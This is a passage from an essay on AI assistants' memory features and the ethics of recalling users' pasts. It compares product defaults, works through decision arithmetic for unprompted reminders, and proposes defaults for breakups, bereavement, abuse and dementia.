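Critics object that the right to be forgotten lets people suppress the truth. The American law professor Eugene Volokh argued in 2000 that a right to control information about oneself is in effect a right to stop other people from speaking. Jeffrey Rosen, another American law professor, warned in 2012 that Europe's proposed right could become the biggest threat to free speech online in the coming decade. He expected companies facing large fines to remove material when in doubt. Readers would seldom notice the removal of pages they had never known about.

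Defenders reply that delisting leaves the article online and affects only searches for a name. Costeja's creditors could still consult the newspaper, and the public-interest test protects reports about people in public life. Organisations also do not always grant requests when they are unsure. The EDPB found that some online publishers refused requests on free-expression grounds but had no record of having weighed the requester's interests.

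In a personal archive, the objection is strongest when applied to Daniel's own words. Nobody can keep an honest diary without writing about other people, and a former partner who could edit Daniel's would have great power over his account of his own life. The usual reply is also weaker here, because a private email harms Marta less than a link that anyone could find harmed Costeja.

The assistant's note about her drinking is different, because Daniel did not write it. The company can erase it without stopping him from believing the same thing or writing it down himself. He could answer that he relies on the assistant's notes much as Otto relies on his notebook, so erasing one at her request would interfere with his memory. That claim would be stronger if he had read the note and confirmed it.

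## What should assistants do about the past by default?

Costeja had to complain to a regulator, and Marta would have to argue her case to a company. Most people will do neither, so how their assistant handles their past will depend mainly on its default settings.

The main assistants have quite different default settings. The settings below come from Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google's help page for Personal Intelligence, OpenAI's help page on memory, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*. Recall is a Windows feature that saves pictures of the screen and makes them searchable. The details for Computer History, OpenAI's activity log for the Mac, come from Tarre's *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS* (2026).

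| Feature | On at the start? | What it draws on | How long it keeps things | Sensitive topics | What it does unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Personal Intelligence | No | Past chats and any connected Google apps, such as Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube | Chats for 18 months; emails and photos stay in their own apps | May use whatever the user said in chats | Personalises each new chat once it is on |
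| ChatGPT memory | No single default; controls vary by plan and region | Past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps | Saved memories until the user deletes them | Can appear if the user mentioned them | Adds details that seem relevant |
| Computer History | No | Clicks, typing and app switches in approved apps and websites | Events for up to 48 hours; memories until the user deletes them | The user has to exclude the apps concerned | May suggest automating repeated work |
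| Claude memory | Yes on personal plans, no on Team and Enterprise | Chats and some longer tasks | Until the user deletes it, even if the chat has gone | Not saved unless the user opts in | Carries remembered details into new chats |
| Windows Recall | No | Regular pictures of the screen | Until storage fills up, unless the user sets a time limit | Filters passwords, card numbers and national ID numbers | Builds its home page from recent pictures |

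The companies are most careful about mailboxes and screens, which these systems cannot read until somebody agrees. Conversations get less protection, at least from Claude on personal plans. Yet people may tell a chatbot things they would never put in an email, such as the fears and goals Dash and colleagues found among ChatGPT's saved memories.

Anthropic is the strictest of the four about what an assistant may remember. By default, Claude does not save information about topics such as health, religion, politics or gender identity. If a user allows these topics, a notice appears each time Claude saves something about one. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which is health information that a person planning meals would like Claude to know. Claude never saves some kinds of information, including criminal history,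 immigration status and government ID numbers, even if the user asks.

The ban on criminal history has much the same effect as the British law on spent convictions, because an old offence does not come up in every later conversation. But a man who wants help explaining a conviction to employers has to describe it again each time. The ban also covers only memory, and searching past chats is a separate feature, so Claude could presumably still find a conversation where he discussed the offence.

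### How Recall lost its automatic start

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft backtracks on new Recall feature*, early testers found it switched on by default. Customers and officials objected. Within weeks, Microsoft responded with *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), which said Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on, require proof of identity to open, and have stronger encryption. On 13 June the company also postponed the public preview and sent the feature to volunteer testers first.

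Recall had security failings as well as a bad default. Frischholz's *Ohne Datenschutz-Desaster?* reports that Microsoft did not encrypt the data securely at first, and that the repairs came too late to save Recall's reputation. The filter for sensitive information also has gaps. Part of a blocked website can still appear in a picture if another page embeds it, according to Microsoft's *Filtering apps, websites, and sensitive information in Recall*. Chipp.in, a technology blog, quotes The Register as calling the filter "good, but not good enough". Even if the filter worked perfectly, it would let through a letter from a divorce lawyer, because it looks for card numbers.

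OpenAI also moved away from screenshots. Its research preview Chronicle relied on them, but Computer History, which replaced it in August 2026, records events such as clicks and typing. What people type can be just as private as a screenshot. Tarre notes that Computer History does not encrypt the resulting memory files, so other programs running under the same user account may be able to read them.

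In October 2026, Microsoft was reported to be testing a more radical change, an app called Context Vault, code-named Project Pantheon, that saves only what the user hands to it, such as a web page, a file or copied text. Microsoft has not announced it. Huculak (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*, points out that users would have more control but would have to remember to save whatever they might want later. The first reactions were still rather negative, according to TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*.

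An archive of chosen items, much like a diary, depends on people guessing what will matter to them. Sellen and colleagues found that pictures taken automatically brought back more memories than pictures students had chosen to take, so people are not very good at guessing. But a bad guess harms only the chooser's memory, whereas Recall could fill up with other people's messages without anybody intending it.

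### How often people change a default

Research on other kinds of choice suggests that most people leave defaults alone. Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002), in *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, asked people who had completed an online health survey whether the researchers could contact them about more surveys. 48% agreed when they had to tick a box to agree, compared with 96% when they had to tick a box to refuse. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, found that defaults also matter when the stakes are higher. After an American company began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically, 86% of them took part, compared with 49% of people hired the year before.

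Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) combined 58 studies in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* and found that defaults shifted people's choices by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, though the effect varied a lot across studies. None of the studies involved an AI assistant, and people might be quicker to change a setting after an assistant had mentioned a dead parent. But they may not know the setting exists. Pinter and colleagues interviewed people whom Facebook had already upset, and one of them learned only during the interview that he could block his wife from his Facebook memories.

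People may keep a default because they like it, because they take it for a recommendation, or because they never noticed it. Only the first is good evidence that the default suits them. Asking people to choose does not fully solve the problem either. Windows offers Recall when people set up a new computer, and Chipp.in notes that someone rushing through the setup could easily switch it on.

### When to bring something up

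An assistant that might mention something from the past unasked is making a bet. Let *p* be the chance that the user would welcome it, *B* the benefit if they do, and *H* the harm if they don't. If saying nothing counts as zero, speaking is worth

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H*

on average. This is above zero only when

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose an unwelcome photo hurts nine times as much as a welcome one pleases, so *B* is 1 and *H* is 9. The assistant should then show a photo only if the chance that it is welcome is above 9/10. At 95% the average gain is 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, while at 85% it is 0.85 − 1.35 = −0.5. Under these assumptions, software that is right 85% of the time would make its users worse off.

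The threshold falls when the possible harm is small. If an unwanted reminder of a favourite café annoys a user about as much as a wanted one helps, the assistant needs only a better than even chance that the user wants the reminder.

The rule assumes that silence costs nothing, which is often false. If the assistant fails to mention that a user once had a bad reaction to a drug, the user loses far more than a moment's pleasure. Let *S* be the loss from staying silent about something the user needed. The threshold becomes

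*p* > *H* / (*B* + *S* + *H*)

When *B* is 1, *H* is 9 and *S* is 40, it falls from 90% to 18%. A single setting for how readily an assistant should bring up the past would therefore be wrong for either holiday photos or drug reactions.

The formula also works only if somebody knows the numbers. The same picture of a dead parent may be precious to one mourner and unbearable to another, so a company that fits *B* and *H* to its average user will keep hurting the same minority. Companies can measure taps and shares more easily than grief, which probably leads them to overestimate *B*. The formula also leaves out everyone but the user, such as a sister whose old accusation the assistant brings up.

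### Waiting to be asked

The simplest default would be for assistants to bring up the past only when asked. This would have prevented what happened to Meyer on Christmas Eve, and it doesn't require assistants to guess how anyone feels.

The drawback is that people can't ask for what they have forgotten. The MyLifeBits team almost never watched their old videos until a screensaver played them. But rereading old entries brought no measurable benefit in the Echo trials, so people might not lose much happiness if the reminders stopped. Nobody has run the same test with old family videos, though.

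A strict version of the rule would also rule out help that almost everyone wants. For example, OpenAI says ChatGPT may use a remembered diet or location to word a web search for restaurants. A more workable version would let assistants use everyday preferences freely but mention events, relationships or losses only when the user asks. The line is not always clear, because a preference can become a reminder of a loss, as a woman's usual takeaway order for two might after her husband leaves.

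Whatever the rule is, turning the feature off should be easy and should last. Google let users of Personal Intelligence switch it off for one chat, but it came back on in the next.

### Asking first, and asking well

Meyer's own proposal was that software should ask. In the example with *B* at 1 and *H* at 9, suppose the question itself costs every user 0.5 in bother or unease, and that people who don't want the memory say no. Asking is then worth *p* − 0.5 on average:

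| Chance of a welcome | Show it | Ask first | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −5.0 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 70% | −2.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 97% | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |

Asking is the best choice between 50% and about 94%, which probably covers most old material. But asking can itself do harm if the question reveals what the material is. "Would you like to see a photo of Rebecca?" causes most of the harm that showing the photo would. "There are some family pictures from 2014. Do you want to look back at that year?" is safer, though it could still hurt someone who associates that year with a single event.

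An assistant also needs to know when to ask before mentioning a record, and the categories in privacy law are a poor guide to which records are painful. A gluten allergy counts as sensitive information, though few people mind discussing it. A picture of a picnic falls into no protected category, but it may be the last one taken of a child. Anthropic's notices don't address this problem because they cover saving information, not mentioning it. The user's own words are a better guide, and a record's age is a fair one too, since the meaning of an old record has had more time to change.

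Nobody seems to have tested this default with a real archive. The arithmetic supports it only if people answer honestly and the questions are rare. If an assistant asked every day, users would soon tap "yes" without reading, as they do with cookie banners.

### Less weight for old records

When a man asks what his sister is like, an assistant should by default give her recent emails more weight than those from 2014. This default has the best technical support of those considered here. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, agents that treated old and new evidence alike sometimes did worse than agents with no memory at all. Anderson and Schooler found that the need for a piece of information falls steadily with time. Gangwar (2026) reports in *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* that ChatGPT can now update its memories over time to keep them relevant.

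But some old records matter as much as recent ones, such as a penicillin allergy noted in 2009 or a written promise to repay a loan. Assistants should therefore discount old records when answering questions about what a person is like or prefers now, but not when answering questions about what happened.

The evidence for this default is about accuracy. The default might also make people kinder to each other, but that is a guess. It would at least stop an assistant from describing someone by their worst month when that month is long over.

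### Going quiet after a breakup or a death

After a user separates from a partner or loses someone to death, an assistant could avoid raising anything connected with that person for a while, unless the user asks. The interviews by Pinter and colleagues show why people would want this. They also show that blocking a name is not enough, because former partners kept reappearing through in-laws and mutual friends. A language model that reads the whole message is more likely than Facebook's filters were to recognise that "the four of us in Cornwall" includes a former partner.

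The assistant still has to learn that a major change has happened in the user's life. Inferring a divorce from a mailbox is intrusive and error-prone, so it is safer to wait for the user to mention it. If a user writes "my wife and I have separated" in any chat, the assistant could respond by asking once whether it should stop bringing her up.

An assistant that stops bringing up someone who has died must still pass on practical information. A widow doesn't want a cheerful album of her husband in the first month, but she does need to know that his car insurance renews on Friday. The assistant could stop showing her photographs, anniversary reminders and restaurant suggestions but keep reminding her of bills and legal deadlines. Some mourners would hate this arrangement. One commenter on Meyer's post, for example, was upset because the software had left out a dead mother.

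No one knows how long an assistant should stay quiet about a death. The forgiveness studies found fast change at first and slower change later, with no natural end point, and they concerned wrongs rather than bereavement. An assistant could ask again, in neutral words, after a few months. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" control already suppresses reminders, but users have to find it while grieving and apply it to one remembered detail at a time.

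### The gist before the exact words

Suppose a man asks an assistant what his sister said about a loan. The assistant could quote the angriest paragraph from her emails, or it could say that the two of them fell out over a debt in 2014, that she apologised for her tone, and that the emails are there if he wants to read them.

Showing the user a summary of an old quarrel before the original fits what is known about forgiveness, which seems to go with a more abstract view of the wrong and doesn't require forgetting the facts. It also gives the user a moment to decide whether to read on. The evidence is indirect, because no study has compared people who got a summary with people who got the original.

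A summary can do harm by leaving out an apology, which makes a message seem harsher than it was, or by playing down a threat to someone who is frightened. The original messages must therefore be kept and be easy to open. The LifeDialBench results are another reason to keep them. When the user asks a simple factual question, such as the amount of a loan, a summary only gets in the way, and the assistant should give the figure.

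### Sources and dates

When an assistant answers a question about a person, it should show the records it used and their dates. If the man sees "Based on 30 emails, 28 of them from March 2014", he can judge how far to trust the answer better than he could from a general warning that AI makes mistakes. In Shang and colleagues' study, people used extracts of this kind to catch an AI model's mistakes about them.

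Claude and ChatGPT already do part of this. When Claude refers to earlier conversations, it links to them and lets users delete them. ChatGPT can list the chats, files or emails that shaped a reply, though OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor. It sometimes also lets users mark a source as not relevant.

This default adds little burden, and it would be the easiest to justify making universal. But a link puts the painful words one tap away, which works against starting with the gist. Sources can also disappear before the conclusions drawn from them. If a user deletes a chat, Claude keeps any memory it made from that chat until the user deletes the memory too. Computer History likewise discards its events within two days and keeps the summaries. An assistant may then make a confident claim that neither it nor the user can check.

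Assistants should treat a missing record as carefully as an existing one. "I found no message about that" is accurate, but "she never told you" may be false. She may have said it in a phone call that nobody recorded, and the user could then wrongly accuse her of lying.

### Searches about other people

Current products mostly encourage users to include information about other people. Google promotes Personal Intelligence as offering insights about "your relationships, and people in your world", and Claude's memory covers the people in a user's work and life. OpenAI advises users to pause Computer History around people who have not agreed to it, but this relies on the user, who has the least reason to do so.

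A ban on searching for a named person would protect friends and former partners, but it would make an archive nearly useless. For example, a daughter could not use it to find out when her father's memory began to fail. Users could also get around the ban easily, since "my brother's ex" identifies somebody as well as a name does.

A narrower limit looks more sensible. The assistant would answer questions about other people, but would not save conclusions about their health, sexuality or character unless asked to. Daniel could still find Marta's messages, but the assistant would not have written the note about her drinking. He would lose very little, because he could always ask again. The support for this limit comes from law and from people's stated discomfort at being recorded, not from any trial, so nobody knows whether it would make friends more willing to confide.

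### Expiry dates

In *Delete* (2009), Mayer-Schönberger proposed that software should prompt people for an expiry date whenever they save a file, much as it prompts them for a name. The software would delete the file on that date, but its owner could change the date at any time. He wanted the prompt to make people think about how long information stays useful, and to make forgetting the normal outcome again.

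Bell and Gemmell would answer that nobody can tell in advance what will matter, and that cheap storage spares people from having to decide. Judging by the research on defaults, people asked to choose a date for every file would probably accept whatever the software suggested, so the company would be choosing for them.

Another problem is that other people may keep copies. In 2009 researchers at the University of Washington built Vanish to make every copy of a message unreadable after a set time, but another team soon found a way to defeat it. Mayer-Schönberger can reply that forgetting can help without being perfect, since a person who has lost their own copy will rarely look for somebody else's.

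Some products now delete old records by default. Gemini deletes saved chats after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or never. Chats that human reviewers have read can be kept for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. The rule does not apply to Gmail, so it would not have deleted the emails from 2014. Recall lets users set a limit of between 30 and 180 days, according to Microsoft's *Manage your Recall snapshots and disk space*. If they set none, it deletes the oldest pictures when its storage is full. The standard allowance is 25 gigabytes on a computer with a 256-gigabyte drive and 150 gigabytes on one with a terabyte, so the size of the drive would determine how long a person's records last, with the larger one keeping them about six times longer.

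Expiry makes most sense for material that nobody meant to keep, such as raw audio, click logs and an assistant's own guesses. A week seems a reasonable limit for guesses, and is the limit one AI companion user wanted for passing moods. Setting a fixed expiry date for letters and photographs risks a permanent loss, and hiding them would usually prevent the same harm as deleting them.

### When the default is wrong

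Almost every default meant to be gentle could harm a victim of abuse. Expiry deletes her evidence, reducing old messages to a gist can blur it, a discount for age ranks the first assault below last week's shopping, and a quiet period after the breakup hides the messages just when she may need a court order. She needs to be able to exempt chosen messages from these defaults and store an unaltered copy where her partner can't reach it. The control also has to be discreet. Claude's notices that it has saved something sensitive are good for most users, but anyone sitting beside her could read one.

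Some features protect her without any action from her. Recall requires each person on a shared computer to opt in separately and to pass a face or fingerprint check every time they open it. It also shows an icon while it is saving pictures, which could warn her if somebody else had switched it on. These protections would help little against a partner who can force her to unlock the computer.

The rule of waiting to be asked fails for people with dementia, who may not know that there is anything to ask about. Mrs B improved because her husband kept taking out the pictures. An assistant could help in a similar way by offering yesterday's photographs at breakfast, although the evidence comes from a couple of patients with other kinds of memory loss.

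The same assistant will eventually hear a widower with a failing memory ask where his wife is. If it says that she died in 2023, he may grieve as though for the first time, and ask again an hour later. Carers disagree about whether to tell the truth every time. Many prefer to talk about the person who died without correcting or deceiving the one asking. An assistant could do that too, then alert a daughter or a nurse. It should not invent a reason why she is late, because he relies on it for other facts. Ideally, while he still can, he would choose how it should answer and name someone to review the settings later. That person could see much of his life, so he should be able to restrict which parts of the archive they can open.

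A healthy adult who asks for everything is in a different position. Suppose the man tells his assistant to show him every word his sister has ever written about money. Rereading it all might hurt him, but the messages are addressed to him and he has asked plainly. An assistant that hid them for his own good would be making a decision that belongs to him. It could reasonably tell him how many there are and offer to start with a summary that includes the invitation to the cottage as well as the accusation. If he declines the summary, it should show him the messages without asking again.

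The assistant should refuse a request if its purpose is to control someone, such as when a man asks it to work out his former wife's new routine from their children's messages. It will not always be able to tell when a request has this purpose.

The assistant also has to be truthful about whether it has searched everything. If it retrieves only the ten best matches, it has not covered his sister's whole side of the story. For a request like his, it should read every message from her, however long that takes, and tell him which years and accounts it could not access.
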